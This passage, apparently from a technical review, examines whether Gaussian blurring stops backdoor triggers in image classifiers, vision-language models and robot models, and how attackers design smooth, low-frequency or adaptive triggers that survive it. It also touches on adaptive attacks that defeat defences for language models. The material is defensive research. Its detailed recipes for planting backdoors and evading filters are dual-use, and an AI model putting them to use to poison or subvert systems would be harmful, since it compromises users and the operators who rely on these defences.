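| Wave pattern | 92.0% | 30.7% |
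| Trigger designed to be smooth | 74.8% | 40.0% |
| Faint overlay | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| Slight warping | 5.4% | 5.4% |

With ZIP applied, attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 40.4% of the time on average, but the rate was about 10% or less for six of the ten attacks and at least 74.8% for the other four. *BDFirewall* attributes ZIP's failures to its use of one fixed treatment for every trigger, an objection that applies equally to a plain Gaussian filter.

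For the six attacks that ZIP stopped, the classifier correctly labelled between 72% and 83% of triggered images. On clean images, the change in accuracy depended partly on how accurate the network was before the defence. Eight of the ten backdoored networks started at about 95% and lost six to seven points, while the other two started below 87% and gained slightly.

On CIFAR-10, SampDetox removed more of the attacks than ZIP, but its average clean accuracy was ten points lower and it took more than three times as long. On traffic signs, SampDetox left average attack success at 24.2% and clean accuracy at 87.5%, compared with 38.0% and 92.9% for ZIP.

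Restoring the image after blurring can recover lost accuracy, but the protection still depends on what the blur removed. Restoration also makes the defence slower than blurring alone.

### Blurring for vision-language models

A vision-language model answers written requests about pictures in text. Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on one such model, LLaVA-1.5, using two question-answering datasets and two captioning datasets. They planted backdoors by fine-tuning the small component that passes visual information to the language model on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The trigger made the model write "You have been hacked lol", either in place of its answer or within it.

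They scale the blur to the image instead of using a fixed window. The radius is 4.2% of the image's shorter side, and the software they used treats the radius as σ. That makes σ about 20 pixels for a photograph 480 pixels high. For a CIFAR-10 image it would be 1.3, a little more than OpenCV's default for a 5×5 window. Relative to image size, this is roughly as strong as the blur that halved the accuracy of *LADDER*'s networks.

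They then mixed 70% of the blurred image with 30% of the original. If the blur alone leaves a share H of a pattern's strength, the mixture leaves 0.3 + 0.7H, so every pattern keeps at least 30% of its strength. Although the blur is wide, the mixture weakens the finest triggers much less than a 3×3 filter with σ = 1 does.

Each cell of the table gives attack success, then the quality of the model's output on clean images, both averaged over six attacks. Quality is accuracy in per cent for the questions and CIDEr for the captions. CIDEr measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

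| Task | No defence | Blur | SampDetox | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions) | 99.8% / 64.3 | 99.6% / 54.0 | 97.5% / 64.4 | 71.3% / 64.1 |
| OKVQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 99.8% / 59.6 | 99.7% / 54.0 | 93.7% / 42.5 | 67.5% / 41.6 |
| COCO (captions) | 99.3% / 123.9 | 96.6% / 121.4 | 83.6% / 121.2 | 56.6% / 117.4 |
| Flickr8k (captions) | 97.0% / 122.2 | 92.7% / 120.0 | 79.8% / 117.6 | 58.1% / 111.4 |

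Blurring barely affected the attacks. In the best of 24 tests, it cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 99.22% to 84.77%. It reduced the quality of captions by about 2% on average, and that of answers to questions by considerably more.

Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the pixels is the wrong remedy for these models. In a backdoored LLaVA, the trigger draws the model's attention away from the written request and towards the part of the image containing the trigger. When they forced the model to spread its visual attention evenly, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger's pixels were intact. Their defence detects this shift of attention and makes the model ignore the parts of the image that cause it. It reduced attack success to less than 5% in all 24 tests, but it requires access to the model's internals.

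A simpler explanation for part of the blur's failure is that the defence mixes 30% of the sharp image back in. In the digit experiments of Lin and colleagues, a trigger at 30% opacity could be enough to activate a backdoor. The patch in Zhang and colleagues' tests was also large, at 30 pixels. If it was a solid colour, it would keep about half its contrast at the centre in a photograph 480 pixels high. ZIP doesn't mix the sharp image back in, and it did better in almost every test. But it was reliable only against the warping attack, whose success rate it cut to between 2% and 7%, so the mixing can't be the only reason these backdoors resist changes to the picture.

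ZIP's results also varied from model to model. On VQAv2, a patch attack still succeeded 98.05% of the time on Qwen2-VL after ZIP, but only 28.26% of the time on InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's score on clean images fell from 66.20 to 52.41.

The effect of blurring also varies between models with different backdoors. On VQAv2, blurring cut the clean score from 68.10 to 27.47 for the model with the warping backdoor and from 68.36 to 67.71 for one with a patch backdoor. For a model with a second patch backdoor, the score rose from 53.65 to 67.32. The underlying model, the pictures and the blur were the same each time, so none of the differences between the classifier studies can explain this variation.

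The backdoor itself may be responsible for the measured loss. Zhang and colleagues found that after some of the defences, including one that flips, shrinks and rotates the image, backdoored models often produced the attacker's phrase for pictures that contained no trigger. Blurring could set off a warping backdoor in the same way, because warping interpolates between pixels, which softens the image slightly. Zhang and colleagues had also switched off the part of the attack's training that teaches a model to ignore other distortions. A model that had learned to treat softness as the trigger would give the attacker's phrase for blurred clean pictures, which would lower its quality score.

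The effect was much smaller on the other three datasets, and on Flickr8k the blur slightly improved the score of the model with the warping backdoor. Counting how often blurred clean images produce the attacker's output would distinguish this kind of failure from a real loss of detail.

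## The case that smoothing stops only unprepared attackers

Most of the triggers tested so far came from attackers who had not planned for a filter. An attacker who expects one can use a trigger made of broad, gradual changes in brightness, which a Gaussian filter barely weakens. Yang and colleagues conclude from their tests that blurring and similar treatments "mainly exploit the specific frequency choice of the default trigger" and leave the underlying weakness in place.

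Some triggers survive blurring, but it is an open question how much harder they make the attack. The attacker may have to poison more images, train a model to design the trigger on, make the trigger more visible or accept a lower success rate. If these drawbacks are large, a simple filter still stops many attackers, but if they are small, it mainly stops those who don't know the published research.

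### What survives a blur

The breadth of a trigger's pattern matters most to whether it survives smoothing. With OpenCV's fixed weights, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels in both directions keeps 93% of its strength after a 3×3 filter and 86% after a 5×5 one. A filter wide enough to erase the wave would also erase every detail of that size in the photograph, and a classifier has little else to use in a 32-pixel image.

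A stronger trigger also leaves a stronger trace after filtering. Attackers can also train the network on triggers of different strengths. When Lin and colleagues used both strong and faint versions of a trigger, the network responded to nearly every strength in between. None of these measures requires the attacker to know which window or σ the defender will choose.

A network may have trouble picking out an attacker's broad pattern, though, because photographs are already full of broad, gradual changes.

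### Why fine patterns are easier to learn

Yang and colleagues explained this drawback precisely when they designed their checkerboard trigger. Their attacker can't change labels, so a poisoned image labelled "aeroplane" does show an aeroplane, and the network could learn the class from the aeroplane alone. The trigger must stand out from the natural variation between photographs for the network to learn it too.

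They measured this with the Fisher discriminant ratio. It reduces each image to one number, a weighted sum of its pixels, and compares the average for clean images with the average for triggered ones. The ratio is the squared gap between the two averages divided by the sum of the two variances, using whichever weights make the result largest. Adding the same pattern to every image shifts the average but leaves the variance unchanged, as long as no pixel hits the limit of its brightness range. The ratio then becomes

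S = (α²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here α is the trigger's strength, δ is its pattern, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how pixels vary together in natural photographs. Each wave in the trigger contributes roughly its squared strength divided by its variance across photographs. If natural variance falls as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, a wave of equal strength and eight times the frequency contributes 64 times as much.

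Their attacker designs the trigger without seeing any images, so Σ is unknown. Yang and colleagues replaced it with the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The score for a pattern g, whose values lie between −1 and 1, is then

λ Σ(g_i − g_j)² + β Σ g_i²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of adjacent pixels, the second runs over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. A pair adds most to the score when one pixel is at 1 and the other at −1. In a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel, every adjacent pair is like this, so only the same board with its colours swapped scores as high.

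They then tested several patterns on CIFAR-10 without any filter, always with 20 poisoned images and a strength of 10 brightness steps. Each pattern's geometry determines its value in the middle column, which in turn determines its score.

| Pattern | Adjacent pairs that differ | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 100% | 95.72% |
| Vertical one-pixel stripes | 50% | 84.01% |
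| Horizontal one-pixel stripes | 50% | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 48% | 33.93% |
| Random light and dark pixels | about 50% | 4.15% |

The theory correctly predicts the most successful pattern but doesn't explain the order of the rest. The last four patterns have almost the same score, yet their success rates range from 4% to 84%. Regularity may account for part of this. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so a repeating pattern produces the same signal across the whole image, while a random one doesn't. Yang and colleagues themselves treat which pattern stands out and whether a network will learn it as separate questions.

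The simplifying assumption holds up. A trigger computed instead from the actual variation across all 50,000 training images, and still limited to brightness, resembled a checkerboard and succeeded 93.48% of the time.

Photographs contain little detail as fine as the checkerboard, so the pattern stands out, and a defender can filter it out without losing much of the image. An attacker could use a coarser pattern, which would be harder to filter out but, if the theory is right, also harder for a model to learn.

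### Smooth triggers

The obvious way for an attacker to adapt is to blur an ordinary trigger in advance. Zeng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with five triggers, made by passing random patches and natural images through a low-pass filter. The attacks succeeded 75.54% of the time on average, and clean accuracy was 76.29%, against 85.50% for a network without a backdoor. The backdoored networks also took longer to train.

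The loss of clean accuracy suggests that the network couldn't reliably tell triggered images from clean ones. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images and gave them false labels. If the network confused the two kinds of image, those labels would act as ordinary labelling mistakes and teach it to misread clean images. A pre-blurred patch would cause this confusion because it has lost its sharp edges and looks much like natural shading.

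Their own smooth trigger did much better. They used a trained network to search for a pattern that had no high frequencies and pushed images towards one class. With the same share of poisoned images, the attack succeeded 97.25% of the time, and clean accuracy was 84.54%, about one point below that of an unpoisoned network. On German traffic signs, the attack succeeded 97.86% of the time and clean accuracy was almost unchanged.

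The network also learned this trigger quickly. After one pass through the training data, the attack already succeeded about 95% of the time, while accuracy on the training images was still below 30%. Zeng and colleagues infer that the trigger contains features that a network learns easily. This fits their search method, which favoured patterns that a similar network already responded to. A trigger can therefore be broad and still easy to learn, at least when the attacker can use a trained network to design it.

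Zeng and colleagues didn't test the smooth trigger against a blur. The closest evidence comes from Miah and Bi, who measured a 94.4% success rate for the trigger after they shrank and re-enlarged the images.

A smooth trigger may still be detectable. Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector, trained without any smooth triggers, caught 55.31% of the triggered traffic signs. They retrained their CIFAR-10 detector for one pass on 20,000 images, half of which carried the smooth trigger. Rejecting the images it flagged cut attack success to 19.72%. The retrained detector also caught an average of 89.37% of images with pre-blurred triggers absent from its training data. But retraining on pre-blurred triggers alone did not help it detect the smooth one, so the defender needs a strong trigger to train the detector on.

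### A low-frequency trigger found by search

In *LADDER*, the most direct test of a trigger built to survive blurring, Liu and colleagues compared four versions of one attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker supplies poisoned training data and knows nothing about the victim's network. An evolutionary search generates candidate triggers, tests them on a stand-in network and keeps those that best combine a high success rate with a small change to the image. The standard version also favours the lowest frequencies, while the other three search the middle frequencies, the high frequencies or the whole spectrum.

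Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, with the filter applied to the test images.

| Frequencies searched | No filter | 3×3 Gaussian | 5×5 Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92.82% / 99.95% | 66.41% / 95.17% | 61.21% / 94.33% |
| Middle | 91.51% / 99.49% | 67.45% / 11.79% | 42.76% / 3.18% |
| High | 92.33% / 99.99% | 67.04% / 5.92% | 42.90% / 2.20% |
| Whole spectrum | 92.54% / 99.94% | 64.29% / 6.32% | 40.12% / 2.52% |

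The four versions used the same kind of network and the same share of poisoned images, so the trigger's frequency probably explains the difference. Against the low-frequency trigger, the 3×3 filter lowered clean accuracy by 26 points and the attack's success rate by fewer than five. The network with this trigger also kept far more of its accuracy under the 5×5 filter than the other three did. Liu and colleagues don't explain this result, and it doesn't obviously follow from the trigger.

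The trigger didn't have to be more visible to survive the filter. The low-frequency pattern typically changed each colour value by about 1.5 brightness steps out of 255. It changed the image as a whole less than an eighth as much as the *BadNets* patch did in the same study.

Using low frequencies has a disadvantage when the trigger is very faint. In a separate test, *LADDER* placed the same random pattern in different parts of the spectrum at three strengths. The "after processing" columns give the average result across eight treatments: two settings each of Gaussian filtering, Wiener filtering, JPEG compression and brightening.

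| Typical change, in brightness steps | Low frequency, unprocessed | Low frequency, after processing | High frequency, unprocessed | High frequency, after processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 86.12% | 81.51% | 100% | 30.62% |
| 2.3 | 95.89% | 91.70% | 100% | 33.31% |
| 4.6 | 99.04% | 96.88% | 100% | 42.41% |

At the lowest strength, moving the trigger to low frequencies lowered the attack's success on unprocessed images by 14 points, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' argument that broad patterns are harder to learn. But making the pattern four times as strong reduced the gap to one point and still changed the image by fewer than five brightness steps.

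The attack also took little computing time. The search took 421 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a single RTX 4090 graphics card, not counting the time to train the stand-in network. It took just as long without the preference for low frequencies, because nearly all the time went on testing whether the network learned each candidate. On a face dataset, the search took about 35 minutes. The attacker also didn't need to know the victim's architecture. Liu and colleagues designed triggers on each of four networks and used them against all four, and the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in every combination.

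The larger burden on the attacker may be the number of images to poison. The attack altered 5% of the training set, or 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, and gave them false labels. The *BadNets* patch used the same number, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether a low-frequency trigger would work with only a few dozen poisoned images.

The claim that smoothing stops unprepared attackers overstates the protection, because some triggers survive it without being designed to. FIBA was the one earlier attack that survived both Gaussian filters, and according to Liu and colleagues, its designers aimed to make it hard to see and did not consider image processing.

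Defenders with access to the training process or the finished model had better options. Liu and colleagues tested their low-frequency attack against six recent defences of this kind. Five cut the attack's success rate to 25% or less and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.2 points, but the sixth left the success rate at 94.9%.

### The coarser checkerboard

Yang and colleagues adapted their own attack with a simple change, replacing single pixels with 2×2 blocks. They also raised the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100 on CIFAR-10, and from 520 to 650 on their 100-class subset of ImageNet. They altered the poisoned training images no more heavily than before. The attacker could also apply a stronger trigger at test time than in training.

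These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after a 3×3 Gaussian filter:

| σ | One-pixel pattern, normal strength | One-pixel pattern, doubled | 2×2 blocks, normal strength | 2×2 blocks, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.97% | 100% | 43.50% | 90.91% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 70.84% | 99.84% |
| 2 | 0.85% | 1.04% | 51.31% | 98.42% |

The two stronger filters stopped the one-pixel pattern completely, even when the attacker doubled its strength. They stopped the block pattern less than half the time at normal strength and almost never at double strength. Clean accuracy was between 92% and 95% throughout, so the filters did little harm.

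On the ImageNet subset, the block pattern succeeded 55.63% of the time with σ = 1 and 53.25% with σ = 2. Making the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time raised both rates to about 84%. The one-pixel pattern succeeded more often here than on CIFAR-10, reaching 42.31% with σ = 1 at the higher strength.

The extra poisoning needed to adapt looks small on CIFAR-10, where 100 images are 0.2% of the training set. It is larger on the ImageNet subset, where the attack poisons only images of the target class, so the attacker has to control half of that class's 1,300 images instead of 40%. The block pattern is also much less efficient than the one-pixel pattern when there is no filter. It succeeded 33.93% of the time with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, while the one-pixel pattern succeeded 74.41% of the time with one.

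Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the block size and the budget together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Their test of a plain 5×5 average suggests that the budget mattered a good deal. That filter leaves 4% of either pattern, by the attenuation formula, yet at double strength the one-pixel attack succeeded 1.36% of the time and the block attack 72.64%. The block pattern's advantage must therefore have come from the extra poisoned images or from the way the network learned it. Poisoning 100 images with the one-pixel pattern and then filtering would separate these two effects.

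A filter with σ = 0.5 leaves 62% of the block pattern and one with σ = 1 leaves 20%, but the attack did better after the stronger filter. Its results after other mild treatments give an idea of how it would have done with no filter. Light JPEG compression left it at 52.81%, and removing only the very finest frequencies left it at 36.98%. The σ = 1 filter therefore seems to have helped the attacker.

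This also suggests that Yang and colleagues may have blurred the training images too. Blurring weakens a given wave by the same factor in the trigger and in the photographs, so the separability ratio stays the same unless the filter or rounding erases the wave. A network trained on blurred images could then learn the faint pattern about as well as the original, and might even learn it better, because the blur leaves less fine detail in the photographs to interfere with it.

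The exact percentages still deserve some caution, because the σ = 2 filter and a plain 3×3 average are nearly identical but gave very different results. The one-pixel attack succeeded 0.85% of the time after the σ = 2 filter and 65.07% after the plain average. The block-pattern attack instead succeeded more often after the σ = 2 filter (51.31%) than after the plain average (23.92%).

The broader result holds for several treatments. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the one-pixel attack's success rate to below 1%, but the double-strength block pattern still succeeded 94.64% of the time. Removing a larger set of high frequencies gave a similar result.

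Yang and colleagues also tried a defence that measures how strongly the exact one-pixel pattern is present in each image and subtracts that amount. On CIFAR-10, the original attack still succeeded 50.04% of the time against this defence. An ordinary blur with σ = 1 did far better, though it requires no knowledge of the trigger.

### Everyday objects as triggers

An attacker can use a real object as the trigger instead of designing a pattern around its spatial frequencies. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They used the photographs to poison face-recognition models. To activate the backdoor, the attacker wears the object and needs no access to the software that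 processes the image.

When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, six of the seven triggers succeeded at least 98% of the time on one of the three networks tested, with clean accuracy of 98% or more. The earrings reached only 69%. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to the earrings' position at the edge of the face, because face-recognition models rely mostly on the centre. They also report that the attack still works when camera processing introduces flaws into the image.

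Large objects should easily survive small filters. If one lens of a pair of sunglasses is a solid dark area 40 pixels wide and roughly square, a 3×3 filter leaves 90% of it unchanged and a 5×5 filter leaves 81%. Small stickers would lose more. A much wider blur would also hide the face, which is the problem Yao and colleagues met with their large square.

Wenger and colleagues found that the attack needs to poison 15% to 25% of the training data, but their dataset was so small that a quarter of it is only about 140 photographs. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned images in a far larger face dataset. Taking the photographs is extra work, but an attacker can paste the object in digitally instead. Wenger and colleagues found that models trained on such images also responded to people wearing the real object.

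Attackers can make a trigger more dependable with more work. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021), the attacker varies the distance, angle, rotation, lighting and noise of the poisoned faces before each round of training. Varying the distance probably also helps the trigger survive blurring, because a face photographed from further away has less fine detail. But supplying a poisoned dataset isn't enough for this attack, since the attacker has to intervene throughout training.

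More recently, Zhou, Wei and colleagues planted backdoors in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements (*Inject Once Survive Later*, 2026). The trigger was an ordinary object in the scene, such as a blue mug. The attacker controls the model before its release and hides the backdoor in the parts that change least when users train the model on their own tasks.

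After such training, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on a set of simulated tasks. Severe JPEG compression (quality 20) lowered this to 87.5%, and the strongest random noise lowered it to 91.5%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the mug as an object rather than to fine details of its appearance, though they did not test blurring.

These rates don't mean quite the same thing as in image classification. Zhou and colleagues calculate attack success as

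min(1, (1 − A₁/C₁) × A₀/C₀)

where A and C are the shares of tasks that the backdoored and clean models complete, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the trigger. The attack therefore succeeds when the robot fails at its task, whatever it does instead. The formula also counts any loss of performance without the mug against the attacker. Compression lowered the share of tasks completed without the mug from 95.0% to 90.8%. If the figures for the clean model stayed fixed, that alone accounts for about four of the eight points by which attack success fell, so compression weakened the trigger even less than the headline numbers suggest.

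On a real robot arm, attack success averaged 79.8%, but even the clean model completed only 29.3% of the tasks. With the mug in view, the backdoored model completed between 2% and 8%, depending on the task.

A trigger that survives compression may not survive a blur. In *LADDER*, the *BadNets* patch still worked 92.59% of the time after JPEG compression at quality 50, but only 15.11% of the time after a 3×3 Gaussian filter. A mug used as a trigger usually takes up far more of the picture than a small patch, so a small filter window would probably not hide it.

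## How to test the defence against an attacker who knows it

An attacker can look up how a Gaussian filter works and guess its settings, since few of them leave a classifier accurate enough to use. A realistic test therefore lets the attacker prepare for the filter. Researchers learned this from adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier that has no backdoor. Many defences against them, of which blurring was one of the first, looked strong until someone designed an attack for that specific defence.

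### An early test of blurring

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, reported that a small averaging filter restored the correct result for many adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then tested a 3×3 averaging filter in two ways.

In the first test, the attacker didn't know about the blurring, and it stopped 80% of the altered images from fooling the classifier. Some stronger alterations still worked, but the attacker had to make them three times as large to be sure they would survive the blurring.

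In the second test, the attacker treated the filter and the classifier as one system. Such attacks use gradients to calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the classifier's scores, then adjust the pixels and repeat. A 3×3 average is a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, like the sums a convolutional layer computes, so the filter acts as one more layer of the network and the same calculation still works. The attacker needed no larger alterations to fool the classifier with the blur than without it.

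Later work still tested blurring against attacks that were not designed to survive it. *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a patch that lowered an object detector's average confidence by 0.681 on pictures of people. A 3×3 Gaussian blur raised the average by 0.640. The patch was made before the blur was introduced, so the result is little evidence of how blurring would perform against an attacker who planned for it.

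### Attacking through the defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven worked mainly by depriving the attacker of useful gradients, which left the classifier's weakness in place. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

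One of the broken defences transformed each image before classification, using methods such as cropping, JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. The strongest versions had kept accuracy above 60% under attack. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its gradients are useless to an attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore ran each image through the real transformation but calculated the gradients as if the transformation had left the image unchanged. This approximation is good enough because the transformation changes the image only slightly. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. A Gaussian filter is easier to attack because its exact gradients are simple to compute.

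Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked it using expectation over transformation, which samples random transformations at every step and follows the average gradient. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

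Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make alterations that would still work after changes in viewpoint and lighting. They altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a plastic turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

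By 2020, most papers proposing a new defence tested it against an attacker who knew it, but the tests were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen defences was similar to smoothing. It rebuilt each image from only its strongest cosine waves, then passed it to a classifier trained on such images. Its designers claimed more than 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the filter and classifier together and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network. The combination therefore gave no measurable protection, although training on filtered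 images can preserve accuracy.

The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompts that elicit forbidden answers or hijack a model's task. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

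This history shows that a low success rate for attacks that weren't designed to survive smoothing is weak evidence about attacks that were. It doesn't prove that smoothing must fail against backdoors, because an adversarial-example attacker can tailor every image to a finished model and a known filter, while a backdoor attacker usually relies on one pattern, chosen before training, that the network also has to learn.

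### Flipping and shrinking the image

In one paper, Li and colleagues tested backdoor attackers who knew the defence and attackers who didn't. They proposed two defences. One flips each test image left to right, and the other shrinks it by up to four pixels, then pads it back to size at a random position. Both move the trigger, whereas a blur weakens it without moving it.

They then prepared the attack by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images before training. They tested three attacks on CIFAR-10: a solid patch, a faint patch, and a faint symmetrical pattern on poisoned images that keep their correct labels. Each cell shows the success rate of the ordinary attack, followed by that of the prepared attack.

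| Network and trigger | No defence | Flipping | Shrinking by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, solid patch | 100% / 100% | 1.1% / 100% | 1.6% / 100% |
| VGG-19, faint patch | 100% / 99.9% | 0.9% / 99.9% | 1.8% / 98.7% |
| VGG-19, correct labels | 95.6% / 86.0% | 95.7% / 86.3% | 3.7% / 90.9% |
| ResNet-34, solid patch | 100% / 100% | 0.8% / 100% | 1.5% / 100% |
| ResNet-34, faint patch | 100% / 100% | 0.8% / 100% | 1.8% / 99.5% |
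| ResNet-34, correct labels | 98.7% / 96.4% | 98.8% / 97.3% | 4.8% / 98.7% |

Shrinking cut the success rate of every ordinary attack to below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points, but it gave almost no protection against the prepared attacks.

In the table, the preparation seems to barely reduce the success of most of the attacks, but the attacker could poison many training images. The solid patch was on a quarter of all the training images and the faint patch on a fifth. The attack with correct labels poisoned a quarter of one class, or 2.5% of the dataset. It was the only attack that the preparation weakened much, with its success without a defence falling from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19. Li and colleagues explain that a trigger that varies more in training needs more poisoned images.

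The researchers also transformed the clean training images, because otherwise the network might have learned to treat the black borders left by padding as a second trigger, making the prepared attack look more effective than it was. This was a sensible control, but someone who can only add images to a dataset can't transform the rest of it. The experiment is therefore a better match for an attacker who controls training than for one who only supplies data.

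The defender could still respond with a stronger transformation. When Li and colleagues shrank the test images by more than the four pixels the attacker had trained for, attack success fell sharply again.

### Gaussian blur in a multimodal model

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) test blurring more directly in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*. Developers often build a multimodal model from an encoder that turns images, sound or text into numbers, a language model that writes the answer, and a small connector between them. The attacker publishes a poisoned connector that makes the language model write a chosen phrase whenever the encoder's output falls in a particular region.

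This attack has no fixed trigger pattern. The attacker adjusts an image's pixels, each by at most 32 brightness steps out of 255, until the encoder's output reaches that region. An attacker who expects a blur includes it in the calculation. The last column shows how far the caption-quality score drops from its unfiltered value of 0.185.

| Filter | Unprepared attack | Prepared attack | Caption quality lost |
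|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 29.5% | 98.0% | 0.006 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.011 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.5 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.014 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0% | 93.0% | 0.006 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0% | 82.5% | 0.005 |

When the attacker prepares for the smoothing, tripling σ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers attack success by one point. A defender who tested only against an unprepared attacker would instead conclude that σ = 1 stops the attack completely and lowers caption quality by about 6%.

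The result is weaker evidence about ordinary backdoors than it might seem, because the attacker optimises each image, which makes the attack work much like an adversarial example. Wang, Bai and colleagues ran a similar optimisation against a connector with no backdoor and still got the chosen phrase 81.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the full attack, so much of what survives the blur may have little to do with the backdoor. The attacker also had copies of the encoder and language model, and prepared for the same blur that the defender used. Someone who poisons a dataset with a fixed patch has none of these advantages.

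### Who moves last

The defender picks a filter after the network has learned its trigger, so a data poisoner can't change the learned pattern in response. The poisoner can still change how strongly to apply the pattern, because the triggered image arrives after the filter is in place.

If a filter leaves a fraction H of a pattern's strength (the attenuation factor), the attacker can restore the original strength by submitting the pattern 1/H times as strong. A 3×3 filter with σ = 1 leaves 0.20 of a checkerboard of 2×2 blocks, so a pattern of 10 brightness steps has to become one of 50, which is visible but possible. The same filter leaves about 0.009 of a one-pixel checkerboard, which would have to exceed 1,000 steps on a scale that stops at 255. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that doubling the strength made the block pattern work again but did not help the one-pixel pattern.

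Choosing the filter after training therefore helps against fine triggers, but the advantage may not last. Many operators retrain their models on fresh data, and an attacker who has learned about the filter in one version can poison the data for the next. A defender who blurs the training images doesn't have this advantage, because they have to choose the filter before training begins.

A model supplier has more freedom because it can shape the trigger and the weights together. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *TROJANZOO*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. Shrinking test images and enlarging them again lowered the success of six of eight attacks by at most 5.4 points, even though none of the attackers had prepared for it. The treatment also lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Miah and Bi found the same kind of treatment far more effective against a patch,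 so the result depends heavily on the trigger and on how the attacker trained the network.

Pang and colleagues also adapted their strongest attack to a defence that passes each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs it. With a 6×6 trigger, the adaptation raised attack success by 80%. Larger triggers made adaptation easier because they gave the attacker more pixels to optimise.

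Adapting an attack to one defence can make it easier to detect with another. STRIP mixes each input with clean images and checks whether the prediction is suspiciously stable. When Pang and colleagues adapted the attack to STRIP, a tool that inspects the network's neurons detected signs of a backdoor in every class. This is a reason to combine a filter with a check of the model itself. But the attacker had prepared only for STRIP, so the combination still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about both defences.

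If the attacker and defender can always respond to each other, a test needs a stopping point. Clean accuracy provides one, because the defender can't use a filter that makes the classifier useless on clean images. The defence should therefore be tested against an attacker who has prepared for every Gaussian filter that keeps clean accuracy acceptable. Whichever side moves last, this attacker has already prepared for any usable Gaussian filter the defender switches to.

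### Keeping the filter secret or random

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner accept that a defender can keep some things secret, but argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and submit queries. Hiding σ and the window size does little to stop such an attacker, who can try the trigger at several strengths and keep one that works. A broad trigger takes even less testing, because it survives nearly every filter that leaves the photograph usable.

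Nasr and colleagues tested how much secrecy helps MELON, a defence for language models. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. Their attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76% of the time without that knowledge, so secrecy helped but did not stop most attacks.

Randomness is harder to assess. Expectation over transformation defeated random resizing, but Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger alteration. Carlini and Wagner's attack on a defence that switches off neurons at random still succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 the alterations had to be about five times as large, though they remained invisible. Of the ten defences they tested, this was the only one they didn't consider completely broken. For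 a data poisoner, the equivalent would be needing more poisoned images, as in Li and colleagues' attack with correct labels.

Defenders can also easily mistake randomness for robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five warning signs of a defence that merely hides its gradients, such as random guessing that finds errors an optimised attack misses. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. The signs don't cover every case, so a random defence can pass the checklist and still fall to a better attack.

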